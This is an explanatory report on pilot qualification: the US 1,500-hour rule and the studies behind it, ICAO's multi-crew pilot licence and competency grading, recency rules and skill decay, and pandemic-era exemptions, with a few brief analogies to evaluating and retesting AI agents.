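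The review is weaker evidence against the hours requirement than it may seem. It covered only accidents, so it could not show whether crews with low-hour first officers crashed more often than other crews. Investigators also tend to report what a pilot did wrong, and seldom name low flight hours as the cause. The review also sorted accidents by the first officer's hours at the time of the accident, so it would miss a captain who joined an airline with 618 hours and poor instrument skills and crashed three and a half years later.

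The law also stopped the FAA from giving more credit for more useful hours. The industry committee had proposed weighting hours so that an hour of flying more like airline work would count for more than an hour circling a local airfield. The FAA saw value in the idea but thought it would be hard to administer. It also concluded that the Act did not allow it, because Congress had provided for credit for academic courses but not for experience. For the same reason, flight instructors get no reduction in required hours for teaching, although the FAA agreed that teaching sharpens a pilot's skills.

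### The Pilot Source Studies

The best-known evidence on hours comes from a series of studies by researchers at several universities. They collected airlines' records on newly hired pilots and compared each pilot's background with whether the pilot needed extra training sessions and whether they finished training.

| Study | Pilots | Regional airlines | Hours at hiring associated with better results |
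|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2,156 | 6 | 501–1,000 |
| 2012 | 4,024 | 7 | 1,001–1,500 |
| 2015 | 6,734 | 19 | 1,500 or fewer |

The first *Pilot Source Study* also found that pilots with an aviation degree did significantly better in training, while earlier work as an airline or corporate pilot made no significant difference. The 2012 study used a convenience sample of airlines that had not taken part before. It confirmed most of the earlier results, including the advantage of an aviation degree, but found a different best range of hours, according to the *2015 Pilot Source Study*. *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Bjerke and colleagues, 2016) then looked at pilots hired after the law took effect. Pilots with 1,500 hours or fewer, recent graduates, and pilots who had come from another airline each needed less extra supervised line flying and less extra recurrent training.

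The pilots with the most hours did not do best in any of the three studies, which suggests that skill at this stage does not rise steadily with hours. The FAA quoted the conclusion of a journal article on the 2012 results: "flight hours are not a good predictor of performance".

But the studies cannot show that fewer hours make a better pilot. An airline that hired someone with 600 hours in 2007 could choose a promising graduate, while an applicant who still had no airline job after 3,000 hours may have been turned down by other airlines. The problem got worse after 2013, when anyone hired with fewer than 1,500 hours had to come from the military or an approved degree course, so comparing pilots by hours partly meant comparing them by schooling. The best range also shifted between 2010 and 2012, which is another reason not to treat any one range as ideal.

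The outcome measured is also narrow. Extra training sessions cost an airline money and may be an early sign of trouble, but they are only a distant proxy for accidents. The captain of flight 3407 would have counted as a pilot who needed extra training, but so would many others who went on to fly safely for decades. Smith, Smith and colleagues, who wrote *Pilot Source Study 2015*, also mostly worked at universities with aviation programmes, which have an interest in the findings because their graduates benefit from the reduced minimums.

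Many of the 165 commenters who wanted fewer than 1,000 hours for graduates relied on the 2010 study. The FAA responded by citing the 2012 study, in which the 1,001–1,500-hour group had done best, and kept the minimum at 1,000.

### Two candidates with 1,500 hours

Two hypothetical 22-year-olds apply for the restricted certificate based on their flight hours alone. The figures are invented, but the first candidate resembles the first officer of flight 3407 when Colgan hired her.

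| | Instructor in Phoenix | Second pilot on a business jet in Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Cross-country | 210 | 1,100 |
| More than one engine | 50 | 950 |
| Pilot in command | 1,250 | 400 |
| In real cloud | 6 | 180 |
| Winters with icing | 0 | 2 |
| Flying beside another professional pilot | 0 | 900 |

Both pilots qualify, provided the instructor has made up the instrument time wearing a view-limiting hood. Most passengers would probably prefer the Cleveland pilot on a February night in Buffalo, and the committee's weighted system, or something like it, would also rate that pilot higher.

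The table makes the choice look more obvious than it is. The instructor has spent more than 1,000 hours watching other people fly badly and deciding when to take over, which is close to what both pilots failed to do on flight 3407. The instructor has also made every decision about weather and fuel, while the Cleveland pilot has mostly watched a captain make them. The Pilot Source Studies don't clearly favor the business-jet pilot either. In the 2010 study, corporate experience did not predict success in training, and in the 2012 study, pilots with an instructor's certificate did better than those without one.

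The comparison does show that a pilot's total hours can hide a complete lack of experience in some conditions. A pilot could fly any number of clear days in Arizona without encountering ice. Counting the tasks an AI agent has completed under supervision has the same problem, because 10,000 routine tasks might include none of the kind that worries its users. Requiring experience in particular conditions would reveal the gap, but as the cross-country rule showed, such requirements are harder to meet and regulators come under pressure to relax them.

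### The safety record since 2009

Supporters of the rule point above all to the almost 16 years after flight 3407 in which no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. That period ended in January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

The safety record is remarkable, but the rule doesn't explain its timing well. The first four and a half years of the safe period came before the requirement for first officers took effect in August 2013. Airlines may have begun hiring more experienced pilots in anticipation, but they were also making many other changes. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) required training in recovering from stalls and upsets, better monitoring, and remedial training for pilots who struggle. These requirements match the failures on flight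 3407 far more closely than total hours do. New limits on pilots' duty hours followed in January 2014, and the FAA added further training for captains in 2020. The pre-test course was also introduced during this period.

Nobody can separate the effect of the 1,500-hour requirement from that of the other changes, because there were so many changes and so few crashes. Fatal airline accidents were already rare enough that a safe decade might have followed without the rule. Other countries let first officers start with far fewer hours, some of them through the competency-based multi-crew pilot licence.

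Cargo airlines, which come under the same rule, had a worse record. In 2019 an Atlas Air cargo jet crashed in Texas, killing the three people aboard. The NTSB blamed the first officer's reaction to an unexpected change of flight mode. He had about 5,000 hours and a history of training failures at several airlines. The captain of flight 3407 had a similar training history. One accident cannot show that hours are useless, but this one shows that an hours requirement can let through a pilot who has repeatedly failed in training.

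### The unions and the regional airlines

Pilots' unions, led by ALPA, defend the rule mainly by arguing that the required hours develop judgement. A pilot building hours is often the only qualified person aboard and must decide whether to take off, turn back or land elsewhere. Over a year or two, that pilot should meet more kinds of weather, faults and surprises than any course can reproduce. If the captain falls ill, the first officer has to fly the airliner alone, and the passengers need someone who has made such decisions before. The unions also oppose weakening the rule because airline flying has been safe for so long while it has been in force.

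The argument from judgement is a good one for pilots whose hours include those experiences. The Colgan first officer had met almost none of the relevant weather in her first 1,470 hours, and the rule does little to ensure that her successors meet more of it. The timing problem weakens the argument from the safety record. Unions also have a stake in the rule, because a high entry requirement limits competition for their members' jobs. That is no reason to dismiss what they say about flying, but their stake matters as much as the airlines' interest in the price of labour.

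The Regional Airline Association, the trade body for the smaller airlines that hire most new pilots, argues that the 1,500-hour requirement is harmful. According to the RAA, pilots spend about 18 months after their training flying small, slow, single-engine aircraft in clear weather. They receive no further training during those months, and their airline-related skills have faded by the time an airline can hire them. Airlines give them remedial training but still see higher failure rates.

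The finding that recent graduates need less extra training fits this account. But many pilots spend the gap teaching, and pilots with instructors' certificates did well in the 2012 study, so the time is not simply wasted. In 2013 the FAA foresaw another possible cause of higher failure rates. With fewer eligible pilots to choose from, airlines offering poor pay might have to hire weaker candidates. The rule would then still be partly responsible, but because it shrank the pool of candidates rather than because pilots' skills faded.

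The most heated argument about the rule has been over pilot supply. When the FAA proposed it in 2012, more than 100 commenters said it would leave airlines short of pilots, and one group predicted a severe loss of flights to small communities within five years. The University Aviation Association expected as many as 2,000 airline pilots a year to reach the mandatory retirement age starting in 2018 or 2019, and noted that the number of new student pilots had been falling.

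ALPA replied that thousands of qualified pilots were on furlough. The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations, another union group, said the shortage was of pilots willing to work for low wages. The first officer of flight 3407 had told her captain that she earned $15,800 before tax in the previous year. When regional airlines ran short of pilots in 2022, several of them raised starting pay sharply. This suggests that low pay had contributed to the shortage, as the unions argued, and that the airlines' concern about cost was also reasonable.

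Would-be pilots also bear part of the cost. The same coalition complained that the university route lets people with money "purchase" their qualifications, and saw no evidence that graduates were better pilots. American Airlines also objected, arguing that good training exists outside four-year colleges. The families of those who died on flight 3407 accepted that some courses might deserve credit, but wanted the FAA to judge each course individually instead of taking 500 hours off for a degree. The FAA partly agreed. It introduced the 60-credit and 30-credit thresholds because it had found degrees with as few as 27 credits in aviation.

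### Republic's request and the 2024 law

In April 2022 Republic Airways, a regional airline, asked the FAA to let graduates of its own flight academy qualify with 750 hours, the same minimum as military pilots. Republic argued that its training was structured comparably to the military's, and that the academy would bring in people who could not afford a university degree.

The FAA refused the exemption that September. It was not persuaded that the academy was similar enough to military training or that the exemption would maintain the same level of safety, and it considered the pilot shortage argument too simple. In 2013 it had justified the military minimum by citing strict selection, nearly a year of full-time flight training and constant assessment. An airline academy could in principle copy much of that, but the airline that owned it would have a conflict of interest because it would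 be waiting to hire the graduates.

The dispute then moved to Congress, which had to renew the FAA's legal authority. Some members wanted simulator time to count for more of the 1,500 hours. Supporters pointed out that pilots can practise handling an engine fire or a stall in cloud in a simulator, but will probably never meet either while towing banners. Opponents, including New York lawmakers working with the families of flight 3407, saw the change as the first step towards dismantling the rule. The disagreement held up the Senate committee's bill in 2023. The act President Biden signed in May 2024 kept the 1,500-hour minimum.

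The 1,500-hour rule was still in force in July 2026, when *What Is The 1500-Hour Rule For Pilots?* (Cowley, 2026) described it as "strict, but very effective". In 2013 the FAA was more cautious. It expected to gather better data on how flight hours compare with different kinds of training, and said it might change the regulation in response. The FAA can still adjust which academic courses earn credit, but giving credit for the right kind of flying would take an act of Congress.

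## The multi-crew pilot licence

The multi-crew pilot licence (MPL) allows a beginner to become an airline first officer after as little as 240 hours of training, much of it in simulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets minimum standards for its member countries, introduced the licence in 2006. Students must complete a minimum number of hours, but they qualify by showing they can do a first officer's job.

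### Why ICAO created it

The idea for the multi-crew pilot licence came out of a meeting that ICAO held with the industry in Madrid in October 2000. According to *Bright Prospects* (Rosenkrans, 2014), participants concluded that ICAO's emphasis on hours was an obstacle to good training for beginners. Jim Dow, a Canadian representative at ICAO, later complained that hour requirements encourage regulators to tinker with arbitrary numbers, reasoning that if 200 hours is safe, 250 must be safer.

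The designers also wanted to change what students practise. A conventional student learns to fly a small aeroplane alone and only later to share a cockpit. MPL students start working in pairs in the second of four phases, taking turns to fly and to monitor the other pilot.

| Phase | Training | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Core flying skills | Flying as a single pilot, including solo | Small aeroplane and basic simulators |
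| Basic | Working as a crew of two; instrument flight | Aeroplane and simulators |
| Intermediate | Crew work in a fast turbine aeroplane; equipment failures | Advanced simulator |
| Advanced | Type rating for a particular airliner | Full simulator, then the airliner itself |

Courses last 14 to 36 months, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In the last phase, the student must make at least 12 takeoffs and landings in the real airliner under an instructor's supervision. ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2020) let a national regulator accept six if the school has shown that its students reach the same standard.

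ICAO's *Personnel Licensing* (2022) sets the minimum of 240 hours but largely leaves the split between aeroplane and simulator to the school and its regulator. The aeroplane time must include a private pilot's minimum experience, plus night flying, instrument flying and recovery from upsets, in which an aeroplane has pitched, rolled or slowed dangerously. ICAO's conventional commercial licence requires 200 hours, or 150 on an approved course, of which no more than 20 can be in a simulator. The totals are not directly comparable, because a conventional student still needs an instrument rating and a type rating before joining an airline.

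The MPL allows its holder to act only as a co-pilot, in an aeroplane that requires one. Before flying alone for pay, the holder needs 70 hours in command, up to 60 of which can be under supervision. A future captain needs an airline transport pilot licence. ICAO and the United States both set a basic total of 1,500 hours for that licence, but they differ on how much flying a first officer needs.

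### Grading what a pilot does

ICAO's framework has eight competencies: controlling the aeroplane by hand, controlling it through its automation, applying procedures, communication, leadership and teamwork, problem-solving, situational awareness, and workload management. Each school adapts the framework to its course, and the regulator approves the result. Students must meet an interim standard before moving on from the early phases and a final standard at the end. Under EASA's *FCL.400.A MPL*, part of the European Union's licensing rules, instructors assess students continuously, and students must also pass a final skill test.

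Each competency has a short description and a list of observable behaviours, which an instructor can see or hear. ICAO describes workload management as keeping spare capacity by prioritising tasks and sharing them out, and lists nine behaviours for it. Suppose a student is flying a simulated Airbus A320 towards Hamburg. Ten minutes before landing, a hydraulic system fails and air traffic control changes the runway. The instructor might note the following:

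| Observable behaviour | What the student did |
|---|---|
| Delegates tasks | Asked the captain to run the checklist for the failure |
| Plans and prioritises tasks | Tried to set up the new approach while descending, then realised there was too little time and asked to delay the landing |
| Recovers from interruptions | Broke off a briefing to answer the radio and resumed it at the right point |
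| Cross-checks actions | Entered the wrong runway in the flight computer and did not notice until the captain pointed it out |

The instructor then turns these notes into a grade. European guidance on recurrent training offers a five-point scale, based on how many of the relevant behaviours the pilot showed, how often, and whether the flight stayed safe. A pilot who rarely shows them and ends up in an unsafe situation gets a 1. A pilot who shows some of them occasionally, without making the flight unsafe overall, gets a 2, the lowest acceptable grade. A pilot who regularly shows many of them gets a 3, and one who always shows almost all of them gets a 5.

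The Hamburg student might get a 2, with more practice at cross-checking. An examiner who scored only the landing could have missed the problem, because the captain had already corrected it.

### Whether instructors agree

Another instructor might give the same student a 3 for sensibly asking for more time. A third might give a 1, because only the captain stopped the student from following guidance to the wrong runway. ICAO's framework leaves room for such differences, because pilots must perform each behaviour to some criterion, such as "accurately" or "correctly", but the criterion is "generally not stated". When researchers have shown examiners recordings of the same crew, the examiners have often given different grades, and those who gave the same grade have sometimes had different reasons.

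Simple percentages can hide poor agreement between instructors. If two instructors watch the same 100 pilots and each decide that 10 need more training, but only four pilots are on both lists, the instructors agree about 88 pilots. If they had each picked 10 names at random, they would have agreed about 82 on average. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved. Here it is (88 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or about 0.33, where 1 would be perfect agreement. High agreement between people who review the work of AI agents could also be misleading, since reviewers will agree most of the time if most of the work is plainly fine.

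European airlines that use competency grades for recurrent training must have a programme to keep their instructors' grading consistent. An airline can have all its instructors grade the same recorded session and retrain those whose grades are far from the rest. This improves agreement, but it doesn't correct leniency that all the instructors share.

ICAO requires instructors to pass a new assessment at least every three years. *Timely Refinements* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports that several speakers at an ICAO symposium on the MPL in December 2013 pointed out the irony that instructors for a competency-based licence qualified partly by counting hours.

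### How graduates have performed

ICAO conducted the largest early study and presented it at the symposium. The study used data from regulators and training schools on 586 trainees in 15 programmes. Rosenkrans reports that trainees took an average of 286 hours to finish, of which apparently only about 85 were in real aeroplanes. They needed about 14 landings in the airliner on average, and one trainee needed 36. All but one of the schools reported that every student had passed the final check, and the other reported a 98 percent pass rate.

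Those pass rates are less impressive than they look, because ICAO had not asked how many students dropped out. It also had no comparison group, and it was evaluating its own licence with data from schools that had an interest in the licence's success.

The results from line training are more informative. Instructors recorded about 21 cases in which a graduate had trouble with a manoeuvre. Workload management was the next most common problem, and some graduates struggled with monitoring the flight in cruise or with landings. Most of these cases led only to a debriefing.

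Graduates flew an average of 105 flights of about an hour and a half each, or almost 160 hours, before their airlines fully qualified them. The US minimum for a new jet first officer is 25 supervised hours, though airlines may exceed it. Because MPL graduates did well with a long period of supervised airline flying after the course, their results do not show that 240 hours of training would be enough without that supervised flying.

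Selection also explains part of the success. Dirk Kröger of Lufthansa's flight school said that the school accepted only about 9 percent of applicants, and that 0.5 percent of MPL students failed in line training. He also warned against crediting the licence with too much, because students who completed line training did equally well by either route if their airline already used competency-based methods in its conventional course. Nick Taylor of Canada's regulator replied that such airlines were the exception worldwide, and that from his limited observation the MPL was "fundamentally better" than the usual route.

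Australia's accident investigation bureau, the ATSB, compared pilots at three airlines using their simulator and line check results. Cadets and other low-hour pilots performed as well overall as colleagues who had joined with more experience. The study suggests that airlines can train beginners well, but it covered cadets in general rather than MPL holders.

*A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Traditional vs. MPL* (Balkan, Soran and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison, using 15 months of flight-recorder data from one airline. The data covered 123 first officers with MPL training and 251 with conventional training. The MPL group had significantly fewer hard landings and fewer landings that touched down too far along the runway. The data came from ordinary flights, with no examiner assessing the pilots.

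The researchers compared the groups on 24 measures, so about one difference would pass the usual test of significance by chance even if the groups were identical. The result for long landings remains significant after a strict correction for this, but the result for hard landings does not. The airline also did not assign pilots to the two routes at random. The study is good evidence that MPL graduates at this airline do not handle the aeroplane worse, but weaker evidence that their training made them better.

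### What graduates may lack

MPL students spend little time in sole charge of an aeroplane. Under EASA's *Experience requirements and prerequisites for the issue of class or type ratings*, other pilots need 70 hours in command before they train for their first multi-pilot airliner, but MPL students are exempt. MPL students must meet the private pilot's minimum, which includes only 10 hours of solo flight.

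Tanja Harter, an A320 captain who spoke for the international federation of pilots' unions, argued that being responsible for one's own life teaches something a simulator cannot. Her argument is plausible, but nobody at the symposium had data on how much solo time is enough. The federation wanted airlines to track graduates until they became captains, and perhaps beyond. ICAO had no figures on how many had become captains or how they performed in command, where any lack of independent judgement would matter most.

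Graduates also depend heavily on one airline. According to the UK CAA's *Multi pilot licence for aeroplanes*, the licence is valid with only one operator until the pilot completes that airline's conversion course. If the airline stops hiring before then, the graduate cannot simply take the licence elsewhere. A conventionally trained pilot in the same position could look for work flying small aircraft, but the MPL does not cover flying alone for pay. Speakers at the symposium wanted an agreed route to employment for graduates whose sponsors did not hire them.

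Some graduates had trouble talking to air traffic controllers. Mitchell Fox, who headed ICAO's flight operations section, said students learned standard phrases by rote and then struggled when real conversations went differently. One suggestion was to let students listen from the cockpit's observer seat, which the FAA now requires new US airline pilots to do.

### Using evidence to choose what to test

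ICAO also allows airlines to use its competency framework for retesting experienced pilots. Traditionally, airline pilots repeat a fairly fixed list of manoeuvres in a simulator about every six months, such as handling an engine failure on takeoff. Regulators built much of that list around accidents in early jets. Engines have since become far more reliable, and modern crews more often get into trouble in other ways, such as misunderstanding the automation or continuing an unstable approach. Pilots also know what is on the list and can rehearse it.

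Evidence-based training starts from data about what goes wrong. An industry group analysed accident reports, recordings from routine flights and cockpit observers' notes. It sorted the findings by aircraft generation, because a crew in an old turboprop faces different problems from one in a new Airbus. ICAO published a manual based on this work in 2013. Since 2020, European Union rules have let airlines with an approved programme replace the traditional recurrent checks with evidence-based training.

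The programme runs over three years, normally with two simulator modules a year. Each module begins with a realistic flight, during which the instructor grades the pilot's competencies. The pilot then practises manoeuvres that depend on handling skill, and spends the remaining time on scenarios that develop the competencies, especially the weaker ones. The data determine how often each topic comes up, so some appear in every module and others only once in three years. Airlines can add problems from their own flights, such as a run of long landings at one airport.

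This makes retesting more relevant and less predictable, but it depends on good data and consistent grading. Past incidents are also a poor guide to dangers no crew has met. Training in general skills such as problem-solving partly addresses this, though accidents are too rare to show whether it prevents them.

### Why the United States has not adopted it

The MPL is incompatible with US law. Even military pilots, who have the lowest minimum under the 1,500-hour rule, need 750 hours. Trainees in ICAO's study averaged 286 hours, mostly in simulators.

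The industry was divided over the MPL both before and after Congress legislated on flight hours. *Time for a change?*, a 2011 article from the private pilots' association AOPA, grouped the MPL with safety reforms that other countries had adopted before the United States. Pilots' unions opposed the licence. In *Multi-Crew Pilot License*, ALPA objects that holders have "limited training" and know only certain parts of the job on one type of aircraft, and it opposes any attempt to introduce the licence.

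ALPA is right that the training is narrow, but so is the licence, which covers only the job the student trained for. The MPL's defenders argue that hours spent alone in a small aeroplane are poor preparation for working in an airline crew. They also point to upset training. In 2013 the MPL was the only pilot course for which ICAO required it, according to Harmut Fabisch, a captain who advised the airlines' trade association. Fabisch wanted students to practise in a real aerobatic aeroplane so that they would learn to push the nose down when their instinct is to pull it up. The captain of Colgan flight 3407 pulled the nose up despite having more than 3,000 hours of flying experience.

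The American objection is stronger on independent judgement, because the MPL reduces solo flying and its defenders have little data on how its graduates perform as captains. But the United States does accept some competency-based training. Since 1990 the FAA's Advanced Qualification Program has let airlines design their own training around measured proficiency, and many large airlines do so. Those programmes train pilots whom an airline has already hired, so they do not replace the 1,500-hour requirement.

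## Recent-experience rules and the pilots grounded by the pandemic

Airline pilots can lose the right to carry passengers by not flying. Section 121.439 of the Code of Federal Regulations bars pilots from serving on an airliner unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of aeroplane within the previous 90 days. When airlines parked much of their fleets in 2020, regulators let pilots go longer between landings.

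### Three landings in 90 days

Under the rule, an airline may not use a pilot who is out of date, and the pilot may not serve. The rule applies separately to each aircraft type, so landings in a Boeing 737 don't count towards a Boeing 777, although the FAA can make exceptions for aircraft it has designated as related.

Pilots can make all three takeoffs and landings in a full flight simulator, provided it is at least Level B on the FAA's scale from A to D. A qualified person must occupy every crew position. Nobody may use the repositioning feature, which can return the aeroplane to its final approach, so the pilot must fly a full circuit before each new landing. Long-haul pilots depend on simulators because an ocean crossing may have three or four pilots but only one landing. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, restoring landing recency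 in the simulator has always been a routine chore for international relief pilots.

A pilot who falls short must make three more takeoffs and landings, in the aeroplane or a simulator, under a check pilot's supervision. They must include:

- at least one takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine, meaning the one whose loss causes the most trouble;
- at least one landing from an instrument landing system (ILS) approach, in which radio beams guide the aeroplane to the runway, flown down to the lowest minimum that the FAA has authorised for the airline;
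- at least one landing to a full stop.

Before certifying that the pilot is proficient, the check pilot may ask for any other manoeuvres needed to justify doing so. Restoring recency is harder than keeping it, because a lapsed pilot has to deal with an engine failure, while a current pilot needs only three uneventful landings in good weather to stay current.

Private pilots follow a different rule, section 61.57, set out in eCFR's *Recent flight experience*. To carry passengers, they too need three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days, and must have been the only person handling the controls. To carry passengers at night, they need three at night, a distinction the airline rule does not make. But a private pilot who lapses needs no supervisor and can restore daytime recency by flying three circuits alone.

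In the six months before flying in cloud, a private pilot must also have practised six instrument approaches, holding patterns, and intercepting and following a course by electronic navigation. A pilot who falls behind has six more months to catch up, and after that must pass an instrument proficiency check. Airline captains are exempt from all of section 61.57 when flying for their airline, if they meet the airline rules.

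### A first officer on day 91

Suppose an Airbus A320 first officer lands the aeroplane on 2, 10 and 28 March and then goes on leave. These three landings keep her current until the oldest is more than 90 days old. On 1 June, the 2 March landing is 91 days old and no longer counts, so she may not fly passengers even though she landed an A320 65 days earlier.

One takeoff and landing in a simulator on 31 May would have kept her current, but only until 8 June, when her landing of 10 March would stop counting. Two would have kept her current until 26 June. Her airline's schedulers therefore have to track the date of each landing.

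She now needs a check pilot and a simulator. On 3 June she makes three takeoffs and landings, including the engine failure and the low approach. If she hesitates over the engine failure, the check pilot can have her repeat it before he signs. If he is satisfied, she can return to work the next day, and those landings keep her current until 1 September.

Her skills did not change much between 31 May and 1 June. The rule needs a sharp limit so that airlines and inspectors can apply it to thousands of pilots using only records, but research on forgetting gives no reason to choose 90 days in particular.

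### Missed checks and long absences

The first officer must also complete periodic training and take proficiency checks. In a check, a check pilot or an FAA inspector tests her on a set list of manoeuvres. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, a captain needs a proficiency check every 12 months, and either another check or an approved simulator course every six months. A first officer needs a check or a simulated airline flight every 24 months, and a check or a simulator course every 12 months.

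These deadlines are looser than the one for landings. A pilot who completes the check or training in the calendar month before or after it is due gets credit for completing it on time. A pilot who has not finished by the end of that extra month becomes unqualified and needs requalification training, which the eCFR defines as training for crew members who were once qualified but have missed their recurrent training or proficiency check.

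A pilot who has been away for a year has usually missed the required landings, training and check. The airline's approved training programme, not the regulation's definition of requalification, sets out the syllabus for each length of absence. For example, Pan Am Academy's *B737-200 Initial Training Curriculum* lists four hours of instruction on aircraft systems for routine recurrent training, but eight for a captain who is up to 12 months overdue.

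| What the pilot has missed | What restores the pilot |
|---|---|
| Three landings in 90 days | Three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, with the required manoeuvres |
| A proficiency check due last month | The check itself, which still counts as on time |
| A proficiency check due two or more months ago | Requalification training under the airline's approved programme |
| A year of flying, training and checks | Requalification training, usually longer, and the supervised landings |

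If a pilot fails a check, the examiner may give extra training on the spot and let the pilot repeat the manoeuvre. If the pilot still cannot perform it satisfactorily, the airline cannot use them until they pass.

Other FAA recency rules guard against crews losing familiarity with an aeroplane type or an airport. Flight engineers need 50 hours on the aeroplane type in the past six months, or a check. For certain difficult airports, unless the weather is good, either one of the two pilots must have landed there within the past year or the captain must have studied the airport using approved pictures.

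### What pilots forget

Researchers have long known that pilots lose some skills faster than others. In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency in instrument flying, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, provided they had learned those skills thoroughly. But they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the next step and visualising where the aeroplane was.

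Wider research on forgetting has produced similar findings. In a 1998 meta-analysis, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles on many kinds of work. They found that people lose more skill the longer they go without practice, and that they lose more at mental tasks than at physical ones.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same pattern in airline pilots who flew often but left much of the work to automation. They recruited 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours in total and 623 in the previous year. Each pilot flew a 747 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

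The pilots still flew well by hand. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, switched off. But when the group flew the arrival to the airport with both off, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses. They missed assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but the difference was not statistically significant.

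The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer, which normally stores the route and works out each step. None of them had recently practised navigating by radio beacons alone.

| Task without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Flying to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
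| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Turning to the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and climb away without an error. The others could mostly tune and follow the beacons, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. They made errors when they failed to check the chart again and work out what came next. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it.

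The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that would normally identify an instrument fault, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 pilots slowed enough to set off the stick shaker, the stall warning that the captain of Colgan flight 3407 had mishandled. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times.

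Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots had stopped following the flight closely because the computer did it for them. During the flights, they asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This correlation fits their explanation, but it could also arise because some people are generally less attentive.

The study cannot show how much any pilot had forgotten, because nobody had given these pilots the same test right after training. The navigation tasks may also just be harder than holding a course, and 16 volunteers are a small sample. The findings are more convincing alongside the 1971 experiment, which tested people after a measured gap.

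Handling skills can fade too. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 57 Airbus pilots on a 45-minute approach and landing flown by basic instruments. It found significant differences between pilots with different levels of practice and training. Casner and colleagues themselves described some "rustiness" in their pilots' handling and recommended more practice without the flight director.

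### Do three landings measure what decays?

Landing an airliner mostly tests the hand-eye skills that last longest. To check the skills that fade first, the FAA might ask when a pilot last diagnosed a false instrument reading or flew an approach without the computer. Its six-month rule for private pilots comes closer to checking them, because it requires holding patterns and course tracking, which exercise some of the skills that the 747 pilots had lost.

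Counting landings makes more sense as a rough measure of recent work. A pilot who has made three landings on airline flights has also planned three flights, briefed another pilot, talked to controllers and dealt with any problems. Three landings in a simulator are weaker evidence of recent work, because the pilot can make them all in one session. The ban on repositioning means the pilot still has to go through the steps between takeoff and landing, but the session leaves out the rest of a normal day's work.

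The pilots Casner and colleagues studied made these errors even though they had flown an average of about 12 hours a week over the previous year, so stricter limits on time away from flying would have done little for them. Routine flights give pilots little practice at tasks the computer normally performs, and the periodic checks meant to fill this gap may not do so well. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments in recurrent training, but they handled the failures no better than the rest. The researchers suggested airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

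The landing rule's count of three is less useful than the way it triggers a harder test. The count is easy to monitor, and a pilot who falls short of it must deal with a problem while a check pilot watches and can ask for more. A company could do the same for an AI agent, using an easily recorded event other than disuse to trigger a demanding retest.

### Longer gaps in 2020

The pandemic kept many pilots out of the cockpit at once. When the recruitment firm Goose surveyed pilots around the end of 2020, fewer than half of those who answered were flying for a living. The true share may have been higher, since pilots looking for work are more likely to answer a recruiter's survey. But many who kept their jobs were flying very little.

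In March 2020 the FAA began to relax the deadlines for airlines. It normally allows no extra time for the three landings, but it gave pilots up to two more calendar months. Under this relief, the A320 first officer could have flown passengers until 31 July, 125 days after her last landing. A pilot whose 90 days ran out on the first of a month could keep flying passengers for about six months on the same three landings.

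The FAA tightened the relief that September. According to the FAA's *Exemption No. 18511C*, airlines were flying more by then, so pilots whose recency expired between October and December would get only one extra month. For recurrent training and proficiency checks, the agency kept the allowance of three months after the due month instead of the usual one. A check due in December 2020 could wait until the end of March 2021. Each pilot could use the extra months only once for each requirement, and the next check would still be due on the original schedule.

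A separate rule, the Federal Register's *Second Limited Extension of Relief for Certain Persons and Operations* (2020), helped pilots outside the scheduled airlines from October 2020 to April 2021. In the European Union, national regulators granted temporary exemptions under an emergency clause in EU aviation law, and EASA coordinated them.

ALPA opposed the September extension. It argued that training centres had reopened and that airlines now wanted the relief to save money. It told the FAA that its safety groups were seeing more errors by crews and that some airlines' software could not track the altered deadlines. As a result, it said, airlines were assigning unqualified pilots to passenger flights, and some had given the same pilot extra time to complete the required landings more than once.

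The FAA answered that training centres were working through a backlog while running smaller classes and occasionally closing, so without relief many pilots' qualifications would lapse unnecessarily. It said it was "not aware of any systemic data" showing that the relief had created an unacceptable risk. It also reminded airlines and pilots that both were responsible for following the rules, regardless of what the software could do.

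That answer would be more reassuring if the FAA had required airlines to compare pilots who had used the extra months with those who had not. To use the exemption, an airline had to give its FAA inspector a risk assessment and explain how it would keep each pilot proficient. By September it also had to take account of its own safety data, such as pilots' voluntary reports and flight recordings. Comparing the two groups of pilots could have shown whether a 150-day gap is worse than a 90-day one, at least for errors that show up in flight recordings. ALPA's evidence did not isolate the effect of lack of practice, because a rise in errors across the whole system could also come from distraction and disrupted schedules.

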